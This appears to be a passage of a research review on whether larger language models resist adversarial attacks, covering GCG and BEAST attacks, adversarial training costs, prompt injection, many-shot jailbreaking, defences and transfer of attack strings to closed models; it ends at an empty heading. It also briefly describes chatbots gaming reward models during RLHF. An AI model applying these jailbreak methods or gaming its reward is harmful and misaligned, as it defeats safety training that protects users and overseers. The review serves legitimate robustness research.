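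Attacks on larger Pythia models took more steps to reach a given success rate, while attacks on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number. Each step also takes more compute against a larger model, because the attacker has to run the model to see how it responds. Larger models therefore always took more compute to attack, but that alone is weak evidence of robustness, since it would be true even if every model had exactly the same weaknesses.

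To make the comparison fairer, the team divided the compute used in an attack by the compute used to pretrain the model under attack. Pretraining takes about 6ND calculations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. D is the same for every Pythia model, so pretraining compute grows in proportion to N. The compute for an attack step does too, so a given number of steps is the same fraction of pretraining compute at every size. Larger models usually still took more compute to attack on this measure, and their value of a was often smaller, so extra compute helped the attacker less. With BEAST on Spam, however, extra compute helped attackers more against the larger models in both families.

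### Adversarial training at different sizes

The team then trained the classifiers to resist attack. In each round they attacked a sample of the training examples, added 200 attacked examples to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and ordinary data. The main experiments used GCG as the attack and raised the number of attack steps from 8 to 64 during training, because a weak attack soon stopped causing mistakes.

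After five rounds of adversarial training, the attack success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds took it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved, so there was no sign of the "robustness tax" that FAR.AI had seen in image classifiers.

Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer attacked examples, to reach the same robustness. They still used more compute in total, because each example takes more compute to attack and to train on. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* points out that learning from fewer examples is a big advantage when human red-teamers have to find the attacks by hand. But when a computer can generate as many attacks as needed, a fixed amount of compute produces more robustness in a smaller model.

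The early results, which stopped at 1 billion parameters, also suggested that larger models ended up more robust however long they were trained. The 2025 study covered a wider range of sizes and supports this less clearly. Large and small models improved at similar rates, so a large model that started out more robust kept its lead but didn't extend it. Scale does make defensive training work better, as the third version of the expectation predicts, but mainly by reducing the number of examples needed.

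### Attacks that the training left out

Developers can't train on every attack in advance, so Howe and colleagues also tested the trained classifiers on attacks left out of training. Training on GCG protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack, and larger models had no special advantage.

Small models gained more than larger ones when they were trained on a weak attack and tested against a stronger one. Training on RandomToken reduced GCG's success against small models from above 95% to below 75%, while the larger models gained little. This reversed an early finding from the same project, in which only the larger models had benefited. The team guesses that small models learn a simple lesson, such as that a strange ending is suspicious, while larger models already have more sophisticated defences and need harder examples to improve.

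Larger models did better when the attack appeared in a new position. During training, the nonsense tokens always came at the end of the input. When the attacker put them 90% of the way through instead, the larger Pythia models kept most of their protection on Spam, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. This is the study's best evidence that size helps a model learn something general about attacks.

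But when the same GCG attack put its tokens at the start instead, no model of any size was reliably protected. The team ran this test only once per model because it takes a lot of computation, so the exact figures are uncertain. The result still shows that even a model with 12 billion parameters can learn only a narrow defense from adversarial training.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, found a similar gap between kinds of attack. They studied models that give each text a score, including rerankers, which sort search results by relevance. Training a reranker against the insertion of irrelevant sentences cut that attack's success rate from 21% to 0.2%. But the success rate of HotFlip, a relative of GCG that swaps tokens inside a text, rose from 98% to 100%, and the attack needed fewer swaps.

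### Attack costs against defence costs

Howe and colleagues also compared what each side has to spend. For each model they plotted the compute used for adversarial training, D, against the compute per example that an attacker needs to reach a success rate of 2%, A. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points for each model fall roughly on a straight line, which means that

A = k · D^s

where s is the slope of the line and k sets its height. If s is 1, doubling the defender's compute forces the attacker to double theirs as well. If s is 0.5, doubling the defender's compute multiplies the attacker's bill by 2^0.5, or about 1.41. A defender who wants to double the attacker's costs must then spend four times as much, and making attacks ten times as expensive takes a hundred times as much.

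The slope was below 1 for every model size tested, so the attacker gains an advantage if both sides double their compute. The slopes were even worse for defenders when the attacks were not part of the training. In 2024 Gleave had said that a developer who wanted attackers to spend twice as much could do so by spending twice as much on adversarial training. The published figures are less favourable to defenders than he suggested. He already thought the balance favoured attackers, because the defender had to spend orders of magnitude more in absolute terms.

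The two amounts aren't directly comparable, though, because adversarial training is done once and protects every copy of the model, while an attacker may have to run a new search for each input. On Spam, an attack using a millionth of a Pythia model's pretraining compute worked about 50% of the time. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute, the same attack worked less than 10% of the time. The defence used as much compute as ten attacks, which is very little for a filter that handles millions of emails.

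Howe and colleagues think that defenders might still win in the long run because developers can also move to larger models. The slope describes what happens when a developer keeps the model the same size and trains it for longer. The lines for larger models sit higher on the plot, so attackers need more compute to fool a larger model that has had the same amount of adversarial training.

A hypothetical example shows how this could change the result. Suppose the slope is 0.5 at every model size, so doubling adversarial training compute multiplies the compute an attacker needs by about 1.41. Suppose also that doubling the model's size multiplies the compute an attacker needs by 1.5 when adversarial training compute stays the same. A developer who doubles both then multiplies it by 1.5 × 1.41, or about 2.1. The attacker's compute has grown slightly faster than the defender's adversarial training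 compute, which doubled, even though the slope for each model is still well below 1.

The argument is sound if the lines keep moving, but it leaves out some of the compute the defender needs. The horizontal axis shows only adversarial training, and a larger model also takes more compute to pretrain. Part of the attacker's extra compute goes to running a larger model, and the developer also has to supply that extra compute for every ordinary user.

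### Trends that changed direction

The long-run argument also assumes that a trend measured in small models will continue in much larger ones. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse, gave good reason to be careful about this. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), who ran the contest, report in *Inverse Scaling* that they received 99 entries and gave awards to 11.

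One of the winners was an early test of prompt injection. The prompt tells the model to ignore any instructions in later input, and then includes one. The score depends on how much probability the model gives to the correct output. In a sample that the organisers checked, people agreed with the correct answers every time. Language models got better with size up to a certain point and then got worse, a pattern that McKenzie and colleagues call inverted-U scaling. Anyone who had tested only the smaller models would have predicted that larger ones would keep improving.

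They group this with other tasks in which larger models seem to rely too heavily on patterns from pretraining and too little on the prompt. Most of the models were only pretrained, not trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. No one searched for the injection that would work best against each model, so this is a weaker test than GCG.

After the winning tasks came out, Wei, Kim and colleagues at Google (2022) tried all 11 on PaLM, whose largest version had 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, they report that performance on six of the tasks fell as the models got larger and then recovered. They tentatively suggest that each task contains an easier, misleading task. Small models can't do either one, medium-sized models do the misleading one, and the largest can ignore it.

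Prompt injection was not among the six, and PaLM kept doing worse on that task as it grew, up to the largest model. When the prompt included one worked example, performance recovered at the largest size, but the 540-billion-parameter model still did little or no better than the 1-billion-parameter one. These models are old, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones. But size trends reversed on most of these tasks, sometimes for the better, so projecting from 12 billion parameters to today's far larger models takes more evidence than a straight line on a plot.

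### Reward models

A reward model scores a chatbot's answers during RLHF, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score well. If some bad answers get high scores, the chatbot may learn to produce them, so in effect it attacks the reward model throughout training. The reward model's robustness therefore matters even when no person is trying to fool it.

Tamber and colleagues compared three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models trained on 26 million pairs of answers. As far as they know, the training included no attacks. Three of their attacks made up to 512 edits to a bad answer to try to make it outscore a good one. The first made crude changes to letters and words, the second used HotFlip to swap tokens, and the third made more natural word swaps proposed by another language model. The fourth attack inserted an irrelevant sentence into a good answer and succeeded if the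 score went up.

| Reward model | Crude edits | HotFlip swaps | Natural swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% | 0.46% |
| 3 billion parameters | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% | 0.56% |
| 8 billion parameters | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% | 2.01% |

The mid-sized model was the hardest to fool with all three kinds of edit, and the largest was about as easy to fool as the smallest. Inserted sentences rarely worked on any model, but worked about four times as often on the largest as on the smallest.

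These results show that developers can't assume a larger reward model will be more robust. They don't show that 3 billion parameters is an especially safe size, because there is only one model of each size, and the Pythia results show how much two training runs can differ by chance. The models also differ in more than size, since the two smaller ones started from Llama 3.2 and the largest from Llama 3.1.

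Tamber and colleagues also show that a weak attack can easily make a defence look stronger than it is. They adversarially trained a retriever, a model that finds relevant passages for a search engine, and attacked it with crude edits. A limited search succeeded 9% of the time against this retriever and 72% of the time against a version without adversarial training. A longer and wider search raised those rates to 78% and nearly 100%. Comparisons between model sizes can mislead in the same way if researchers test only one level of effort, which is a good reason to plot success against attack compute, as Howe and colleagues did.

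### Chat models since 2025

Newer studies have compared chat models of different sizes within the same family. Most report the effect of size as a side result, and their methods vary a lot, but the studies test jailbreaks and prompt injections, which could not arise in tests on spam filters.

*JailBound* (2026) found that mid-sized models were easier to jailbreak than the smaller and larger ones it tested in the same family. The most vulnerable had 14 billion parameters in Qwen2.5, 9 billion in Qwen3.5 and 12 billion in Google's Gemma family. In the StrongREJECT result, however, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was the hardest to jailbreak of those tested, so its ranking changed with the attack.

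Some tests are too easy to show any effect of size. Four Qwen3.5 models, with 4 to 122 billion parameters, all scored between 98.5 and 99.3 out of 100 for jailbreak robustness in *aiXamine* (2026). But *JailBound*, which refined its prompts to make them more effective, found differences within the same family. Near-perfect scores at every size may mean that the models are all robust, or only that they can all handle the attacks used.

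Results for prompt injection also conflict. In *Readable Before Actionable* (2026), injections worked 47.0% of the time on the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and 42.5% of the time on the one with 14 billion, though the researchers had compressed the larger model to fit on their hardware. *INFUSE* (2026) tested agents and found that the success rate for Qwen rose from 20.9% at 14 billion parameters to 25.7% at 32 billion. The rate fell with size in the other two families it compared, from 29.9% to 22.0% in Llama and from 18.7% to 13.8% in Gemma.

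User pressure also has uneven effects. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) tested whether models stick to the evidence when a user pushes them to abandon it. Several medium-sized models did much worse when the user appealed to authority, but some larger models recovered.

Larger models were clearly easier to fool in a few experiments. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) describes an attack that plants a short jailbreak in a model's reasoning instead of the user's message. The smallest model in each family resisted it best. Few attackers can write directly into a model's reasoning, so this result is more useful as a warning about how large models behave than as a measure of everyday risk. Howe and colleagues also note that many-shot jailbreaking often works better on larger models.

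The largest effect comes from a test with no attacker. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models documents to translate, edit or summarise. The documents contained stray remarks that looked like instructions, such as an editor's note or a leftover formatting hint. A model passed if it did the task correctly and ignored three of these remarks. In the Qwen3 family, with step-by-step reasoning turned off, the pass rate fell from 66% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 38% for the one with 235 billion.

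Their explanation is that a small model treats the whole document as text to process, while a larger one reads too much into it, inferring what the writer wanted and acting on that. Su and colleagues found that the gap in probability between the correct response and the distracted one shrinks as models grow. They also recovered part of the loss, up to 15.5%, with reinforcement learning aimed at this problem, so the loss isn't an unavoidable result of size. These remarks are harmless, but real prompt injections exploit the same confusion between text to process and instructions to follow.

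Other evidence suggests that larger models are harder to fool. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) tested three Qwen3 models that search engines can use to find relevant documents. On one dataset, the attack success rate fell from 25.1% to 11.0% as model size rose from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The pattern was the same on a second dataset, but on a third the 4-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the largest.

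It is hard to find a single trend in these results, and differences in method are only part of the reason. Larger models usually do better on ordinary benchmarks, whoever writes the questions. If size affected robustness as strongly, the effect should also appear across different attacks and model families, but it doesn't. Results also vary by chance. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared models of up to 1 billion parameters and found that even those trained the same way differed in which jailbreaks worked on them. In a study with one model at each size, chance differences between training runs can easily look like an effect of scale.

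### From small classifiers to frontier models

With small classifiers, researchers can compare models that differ in size by a factor of about 1,000, using the same training data and a clear definition of success. Nobody has done that with the largest chat models, and it would be extremely expensive. Some of the results apply directly to AI services, because many of them use classifiers to filter harmful requests and answers, and attackers have to get past these filters as well as the chat model.

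In a few model families, larger models are no more robust than smaller ones, which is enough to show that size doesn't guarantee robustness. The prediction that defenders will eventually win is less certain, because it depends on the trend continuing well beyond the largest model tested.

Classifier experiments may make size look more helpful than it is. In the main study, the attacker can only add a short string of nonsense, and the classifier can only give one of two answers. Experiments that use the same simple attacks on every model miss weaknesses that come with new abilities, such as GPT-4's vulnerability to encoded requests that did not work on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

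The study may also understate what defenders can do. GCG is a slow way to produce examples for adversarial training, and Howe and colleagues point to methods that search for attacks in a model's internal activations instead of its input text. These methods use less compute and might improve the slope for the defender. The study also measured the effect of adversarial training alone, but companies can combine several defences, such as separate models that check inputs and outputs.

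## Why does many-shot jailbreaking work better with longer prompts and larger models?

Language models can learn a task from examples in a prompt, without any change to their parameters. This is called in-context learning. If a prompt lists several English words, each followed by its French translation, and ends with another English word, the model will probably give its French translation. People use in-context learning to teach models unusual formats or categories of their own, and more examples usually help.

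Many-shot jailbreaking uses the same ability to overcome a model's safety training. The attacker writes a long, made-up conversation in which an AI assistant answers one harmful question after another, and puts the real request at the end. Each made-up question and answer is a "shot". The model usually still refuses after a handful of shots, but after hundreds it may continue the pattern and comply.

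Researchers had already studied short versions of this attack. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested long ones, which had only just become possible. A model's context window limits how long a prompt can be. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a plain-language account of the same research, the window was about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, roughly the length of a long essay. About a year later, some models had windows of a million tokens or more.

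### Tests on five models

Most of the tests used Claude 2.0, Anthropic's commercial model at the time. A model without safety training wrote the example answers, so producing hundreds of them took little effort. The table gives the share of Claude 2.0's responses that were harmful, for four kinds of request.

| Examples in the prompt | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
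|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 32 | 4% | 18% | 8% | 12% |
| 128 | 29% | 51% | 64% | 40% |
| 205 | 39% | 73% | 68% | 57% |

Anil and colleagues say in summary that the attack had no effect on Claude 2.0 with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256, but their detailed results vary by type of request. Claude 2.0 still refused most violent or hateful requests after 205 examples, while about 8 examples were enough to make it insult users half the time. The longest prompts in the table ran to nearly 70,000 tokens, and the success rate was still rising at that length.

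The team also tried GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B on yes-or-no questions that test for psychopathic traits. With enough examples, all of them gave the psychopathic answer nearly every time, and about 128 were usually enough. Getting a model to give a bad "yes" is much easier than getting usable instructions for a crime, so these results are weak evidence about more dangerous requests. They do show that the weakness wasn't limited to one company's training.

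To compare many-shot jailbreaking with other attacks, some members of the team wrote separate code and ran the attack on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. With 128 examples, it succeeded on 31% of the requests they tried against Claude 2.0. The best of the other jailbreaks that HarmBench's creators had tried on that model succeeded on 2%.

An attacker doesn't need examples on the topic of the real request, which matters because someone who wants dangerous information usually can't write correct answers about it. Examples drawn from every category except deception still got Claude 2.0 to answer deceptive requests. Examples about discrimination alone did not, so variety seems to matter.

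*Compromesso! Italian Many-Shot Jailbreaks Undermine the Safety of Large Language Models* reports a 2024 replication in Italian. Every model tested became more likely to give unsafe answers as the number of examples in the prompt increased.

### The power law

A success rate isn't much use when an attack hardly ever works, because a test with a few hundred tries will probably record zero. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured how much probability the model gave to a particular harmful answer, which can show progress long before the model starts to comply. They found that

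−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C·n^(−α) + K

P is the probability of the harmful answer after n examples, and E is an average over many requests. The negative logarithm is zero when the model is certain to give the answer, and it grows as the answer becomes less likely. Low values are therefore good for the attacker. The other symbols are:

- n, the number of examples in the prompt.
- C, which sets the starting level. With one example, the right-hand side is C + K.
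- α, which sets how quickly each increase in n brings the value down. On logarithmic axes with K = 0, the curve is a straight line with a slope of −α.
- K, a floor that the value approaches but never gets below, however many examples the attacker adds.

This measure tracks the probability of one exact wording, so it isn't a success rate. A long answer has a tiny probability even if the model would comply with different wording.

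To see what C and α do, suppose K is 0 and the attack counts as successful when the value falls to 1, a probability of about 37%. Then C·n^(−α) = 1, so n = C^(1/α).

| C | α | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 64 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 256 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 32 |
| 8 | 0.1 | About 1 billion |

Doubling C quadruples the number of examples the attacker needs. Raising α from 0.5 to just 0.6 halves the number. A defender would most like to reduce α, because at 0.1 (the last row), with C unchanged, the attacker would need more examples than any context window in use could hold.

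### What the examples do

Anil and colleagues think the attack works through ordinary in-context learning. Their main evidence is that the same kind of curve, a power law, appears on six harmless tests, including trivia, logic and common-sense questions. The similarity suggests a shared mechanism but doesn't prove it, because different processes can produce power laws.

"Many-shot Jailbreaking" also analyses a simplified network in which one component averages the information from all n examples and passes it on. The average of a random sample gets closer to its long-run value as the sample grows. In this network, the expected success rate approaches its limit with an error proportional to 1/n, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. This gives a reason to expect a power law, but the basic form of the analysis gives every network the same exponent, so it can't explain why the exponent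 α differs between models.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, recorded the internal activity of two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, while adding more examples before the same harmful request. After one example, the activity resembled the model's usual response to harmful requests. As examples were added, it moved progressively closer to the response to harmless requests, which it resembled after 16.

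Chen and colleagues interpret this as a temporary form of fine-tuning, in which each example affects the network as a training step on it would. Their measurements are more convincing than their mathematics. They derive their formula by assuming that the examples act like training steps. The formula also averages the effect over all the examples, so it doesn't explain why adding more should increase the effect.

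### Larger models

If the attack depends on in-context learning, models that are better at it should be easier to attack. Anil and colleagues tested this on models of five sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. The larger models had larger values of α and tended to need fewer examples. In the made-up case, this is the drop from 64 examples to 32.

This is the reverse of the first version of the expectation, that capability alone makes a system harder to fool. It also differs from the results for nonsense text added to classifier inputs, where larger models were somewhat more robust on average. Unlike nonsense text, many-shot jailbreaking relies on the model's skill at learning from examples.

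A larger α also makes a given amount of safety training less effective. Doubling C multiplies the number of examples an attacker needs by 4 when α is 0.5, but by only about 3.2 when α is 0.6. If larger models learn faster from the prompt, they need a bigger increase in C for the same protection.

It is unclear how general the size effect is, because the evidence comes from one family of models. Anil and colleagues say the attack is "often" more effective on larger models, and their appendix contains an exception. In an older family with up to 52 billion parameters, they fitted curves for two harmless tasks, a test of truthfulness and a set of arithmetic word problems. The larger models started out better at both, but the exponent for learning from examples didn't depend on size.

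Very small models can also seem safe because they can't follow the prompt. In the Italian study, unsafe answers from Gemma 2B became less common at 32 examples. The researchers suspect that the long input made the model produce nonsense, which the test counted as safe.

### Safety training

Anil and colleagues found that safety training mostly raised C and left α almost unchanged, whether they used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on good answers, or reinforcement learning. The model became less likely to misbehave after a few examples, but further examples still increased that likelihood about as quickly as before.

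Anthropic then trained directly against the attack. The supervised version paired attack prompts containing up to 10 examples with harmless answers, and the test prompts contained up to 30. Again C rose and α barely moved. Reinforcement learning on similar prompts, using a smaller Claude 2.0 model, gave the same result. Anthropic concluded that this kind of training "merely delayed" the jailbreak.

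Delaying the attack is enough if the attacker fills the context window before it succeeds, but context windows keep growing. Going from 4,000 tokens to a million makes room for 250 times as many examples, and if α is 0.5, this offsets an almost sixteenfold rise in C. Attackers can also lower C by adding another jailbreak. When Anil and colleagues combined the attack with a competing-objectives jailbreak, which sets a model's instructions against its safety training, the success rate rose at every prompt length they tried.

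Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, reached a similar conclusion with a different formula. They treat the model as if it were estimating which kind of text it is reading and updating that estimate after each example. Suppose the odds that the conversation features a harmful assistant start at one in a million, and each example is twice as likely in such a conversation as in an ordinary one. Each example then doubles the odds, and after 20 they are about even. If safety training cuts the starting odds a thousandfold, to one in a billion, the attacker needs only ten more examples, or 30 in total.

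The calculation is idealised because real examples vary in how informative they are. But for small models trained on artificial data, Arora and colleagues' formula predicted the rest of the curve from its first 5% better than the power law did. They also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after its training as an assistant. This training had lowered the starting odds of harmful behaviour without making that behaviour any harder to learn from examples. In the experiments with artificial data, larger models needed more fine-tuning to suppress unwanted behaviour.

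In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) dispute the claim that training can't change the slope. Panickssery had also worked on the original study. The two researchers first tested a simpler defence on Llama 3.1 8B. Chat models use special markers to separate a user's words from the assistant's, and a company can strip these markers from anything a user types. An attacker then has to invent substitutes for the made-up conversation. Stripping the markers was enough to weaken the attack. They then trained the model to resist attacks that used either real or invented markers, mixing in ordinary conversations and harmless learning tasks.

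When the prompt contained 48 examples of an assistant insulting users, two AI judges rated only 3% to 4% of the original model's replies appropriate, compared with 97% to 100% of the trained model's. On three sets of harmful questions, the share of appropriate replies was 54% to 79% for the original model and 96% to 99% for the trained model. After training, adding more examples no longer helped the attacker on three of the four test sets.

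The trained model learned a harmless pattern from examples as well as the original did, and it wrongly refused fewer harmless requests. Its style was worse in long, ordinary conversations, where the judges preferred the original model's replies more than half the time and the trained model's about a fifth of the time.

Ackerman and Panickssery credit the invented markers for the different result, because without them the protection didn't extend beyond the training set. But prompt length may also explain some of the difference. They trained on attacks with up to 65 examples for insults and 49 for harmful questions, then tested with no more than 48. Anil and colleagues trained on 10 examples and tested on 30, which is a harder test of whether the protection carries over to longer attacks.

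Ackerman and Panickssery projected that, on the set where examples still helped, the trained model would start to fail at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They tested only up to 8,192 tokens. Other researchers have run Llama 3.1 with 128,000 tokens, so it can take prompts much longer than the projected failure point.

### Defences that change the prompt

A developer can prevent the attack entirely by capping prompts at a few thousand tokens, but users would then lose the benefits of a long context window, so Anthropic looked for alternatives. The standard attack requires access to a model through a programming interface, because ordinary chat applications don't let users insert a fake conversation history. A developer can also screen long prompts for fake conversations before the model sees them. Anil and colleagues found that attackers could disguise these conversations by relabelling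 the speakers. This changed C but not α, so a long enough prompt still worked.

Anil and colleagues tried two defences that add text to the user's prompt. The first puts 20 examples of refusals at the front, and against a 205-example attack it cut the success rate only from 61% to 54%. The second puts a warning about possible tricks before the prompt and a reminder after it, and this cut the rate to 2%. They caution that they hadn't measured how the warning would affect ordinary use. Repeated warnings might make a model less helpful to people who aren't trying to trick it.

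Later work suggests that the position of the added text explains much of the difference. Chen and colleagues tested attacks on Llama 3.1 8B that succeeded on 63.5% of harmful requests. When they added one example of a refusal, the rate fell to 58.0% with the refusal at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it after the final request. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, also found that the most recent examples have the strongest influence. The 20 refusals in the earlier test were at the front, with 205 harmful examples between them and the request.

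Chen and colleagues found that the defence had small side effects. Llama's average score on seven benchmarks fell from 33.9 to 33.6, and on one test it wrongly refused 9.2% of harmless requests, up from 9.0%. The defence needs no retraining, so a company could add it to a model it can access only through another company's interface.

Chen and colleagues used existing attacks, none designed to overcome the added refusal, so the success rates may not hold against an attacker who knows about the defence. Because the defence uses the same refusal every time, such an attacker could look for a final request that cancels it out.

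### Length without harmful examples

Longer prompts may weaken safety training even if the examples in them teach nothing harmful. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested Llama and Qwen models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They filled prompts of the same length with different numbers of examples, and found that the attacks' success depended more on prompt length than on the number of examples.

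Success didn't rise steadily with prompt length, either. In their main tests, it peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell as the prompts grew, and rose again near the maximum length. On the Llama models, harmless questions and answers worked at least as well as harmful ones. Even meaningless filler text worked, and the larger Llama models were more vulnerable to it than the smaller ones.

These results are hard to explain by in-context learning alone, since a prompt full of harmless answers contains no harmful behaviour to copy. Kim and colleagues suggest that models instead pick up a general tendency to respond, or that safety training works less well on long inputs. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) also found that long harmless text made models from several developers more likely to comply with a harmful request. They report that, for a fixed amount of compute,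 a longer prompt can help an attacker more than extra attempts.

Dai and Patel found nearly the opposite about harmless examples. They used up to 128 examples and varied the mix of harmful and harmless ones. Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B generally complied with harmful requests more often as the share of harmful examples rose. Adding harmless examples made Llama and Gemma less likely to comply, perhaps because the conversation then looked more like one with a well-behaved assistant.

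Differences between the two studies could explain this. Kim and colleagues' main prompts opened with an instruction that pushed the model to misbehave, and their test set had only 50 harmful requests. Dai and Patel used 1,404 requests and presented the examples as earlier turns in a conversation. Dai and Patel's study is better evidence about what models learn from the examples, but it doesn't rule out a separate effect of length, which Kim and colleagues saw most clearly near the limit of the context window.

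Training also affects how a model responds to harmless examples. Dai and Patel compared versions of OLMo from different stages of its training. After supervised fine-tuning, harmless examples made the model more likely to comply with a harmful request. This effect disappeared after the next stage, which trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The final model still became more compliant when the examples were harmful.

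### Newer models

Several newer models resist the attack much better than Claude 2.0 did. Chen and colleagues found that adding examples still made the attack more successful on Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, but with 256 examples it succeeded on only 10.7% and 12.1% of harmful requests, respectively. In Dai and Patel's tests, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B rarely complied, regardless of how many of the 128 examples were harmful. Gemma and OLMo did much worse, although both have more parameters.

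This can't be credited to capability alone. Anthropic told other developers about the attack before publishing it, and Kim and colleagues note that Meta reported training Llama 3.1 to resist it. Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI did something similar with GPT-OSS-20B.

The exact success rates are also uncertain. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports the usual upward trend in unmodified models with up to 256 examples. But it warns that Llama Guard 3, a model that checks text for harmful content, may count a response as a success when the model has only repeated some of the harmful text that fills a many-shot prompt. Chen and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to judge responses for their main results.

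Even an accurate test with 256 examples would cover only a small part of the longest context windows. If the examples were as long as those Anil and colleagues used, a million tokens would hold about 3,000 of them. If the power law continued that far with K = 0 and α = 0.5, going from 256 examples to 3,000 would cut the negative log-probability by about 70%. The power law may not hold that far, especially in models trained against the attack, but a low success rate at 256 examples doesn't establish that a model is safe at 3,000.

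Resistance to many-shot jailbreaking also doesn't carry over to other attacks that use the conversation history. In Chen and colleagues' tests, many-shot jailbreaking with 32 examples worked on about 10% of HarmBench requests against both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack that starts with innocent questions and gradually escalates worked on 46% against GPT-4o and 57% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

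## Do attacks found on one model work on larger ones?

Attackers can develop an attack on one system and try it on another. If it works on the second system, the attack transfers. GCG, the automated search from the classifier experiments, needs a model's internal parameters, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret for their best models. But anyone can download a small open model, run GCG on it, and try the result on a large closed one.

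When an attack found on a small model also works on a much more capable one, the extra capability hasn't protected the larger model from it. The attacker also saves money, because searching for attacks is cheaper on a small model.

### Automated jailbreaks in 2023

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG, a search for text that makes a model more likely to comply with a harmful request. They looked for strings that worked on many requests and several models at once. The source models were Vicuna and Guanaco, two open chat models, each in versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They then tried the strings on five commercial models with 388 new requests. The table gives the share of requests each model complied with.

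| Target | No attack | One string | Any of four strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The last column counts a request as a success if any of the four strings worked. PaLM 2's figures are also somewhat inflated, because the team checked eight of its responses to each prompt.

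Newer models resisted the attacks better than older ones from the same company, but Zou and colleagues cautioned against treating this as strong evidence that capability protected them. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's responses, so it was partly a copy of GPT-3.5, and an attack that worked on Vicuna was more likely to work on GPT-3.5 too. Claude's chat interface also seemed to filter some requests before they reached the model.

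Transfer rates depended heavily on the source models. Strings found on Vicuna alone worked on at most 2.6% of requests to Claude 1, but a string found on Vicuna and Guanaco together worked on 37.6%. Claude 1 was equally capable in both tests, so a low transfer rate may only mean that the attacker chose poor source models. Searching for too long also lowered transfer rates, because the strings became too specific to the source models.

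### Why attacks transfer

The main explanation for why an attack on one model can work on another comes from research on image classifiers. Ilyas and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exploit real but fragile patterns in the data. They pointed out that two networks trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same patterns, so an attacker who reverses one of these shared patterns in a picture can fool both networks.

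"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether the imperceptible changes that fool classifiers contain patterns useful for recognising ordinary images. The researchers changed the training images in CIFAR-10 so that an ordinary classifier would mistake each class for one particular other class, then labelled the images with that wrong class. A photograph of a dog, for example, might be changed imperceptibly so that the classifier saw a cat, and then labelled "cat". To a person, every label looked wrong. Yet a new network trained on these images correctly classified 43.7% of ordinary test images, when guessing would give about 10%. The visible shapes in the training images pointed to the wrong answers, so the network must have learned something useful from the invisible changes.

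Ilyas and colleagues then trained five types of network on a dataset of this kind that they had made using a network called ResNet-50. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the types that learned most from the dataset, as the theory predicts.

The theory doesn't cover every attack. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have built adversarial examples that don't use these patterns. Those examples don't transfer to other models, and a network can't learn to classify ordinary images from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one set of weights.

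A rival explanation is that models share flaws because their developers used the same data, copied each other's outputs or trained them in similar ways. Zou and colleagues suggest that some transfer may be normal among language models trained on similar sources. The two accounts overlap, since similar data contains similar patterns, but they differ on whether developers can avoid the flaws. If the patterns are useful for the task, even developers working independently will keep encountering the flaws. If the flaws come from copying or from a common training method, a developer could avoid them by training its models differently.

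The mislabelling experiment is strong evidence for shared patterns in photographs but weaker evidence about jailbreaks, because whether a chatbot refuses depends heavily on its safety training, which differs between companies.

### Triggers that failed to transfer

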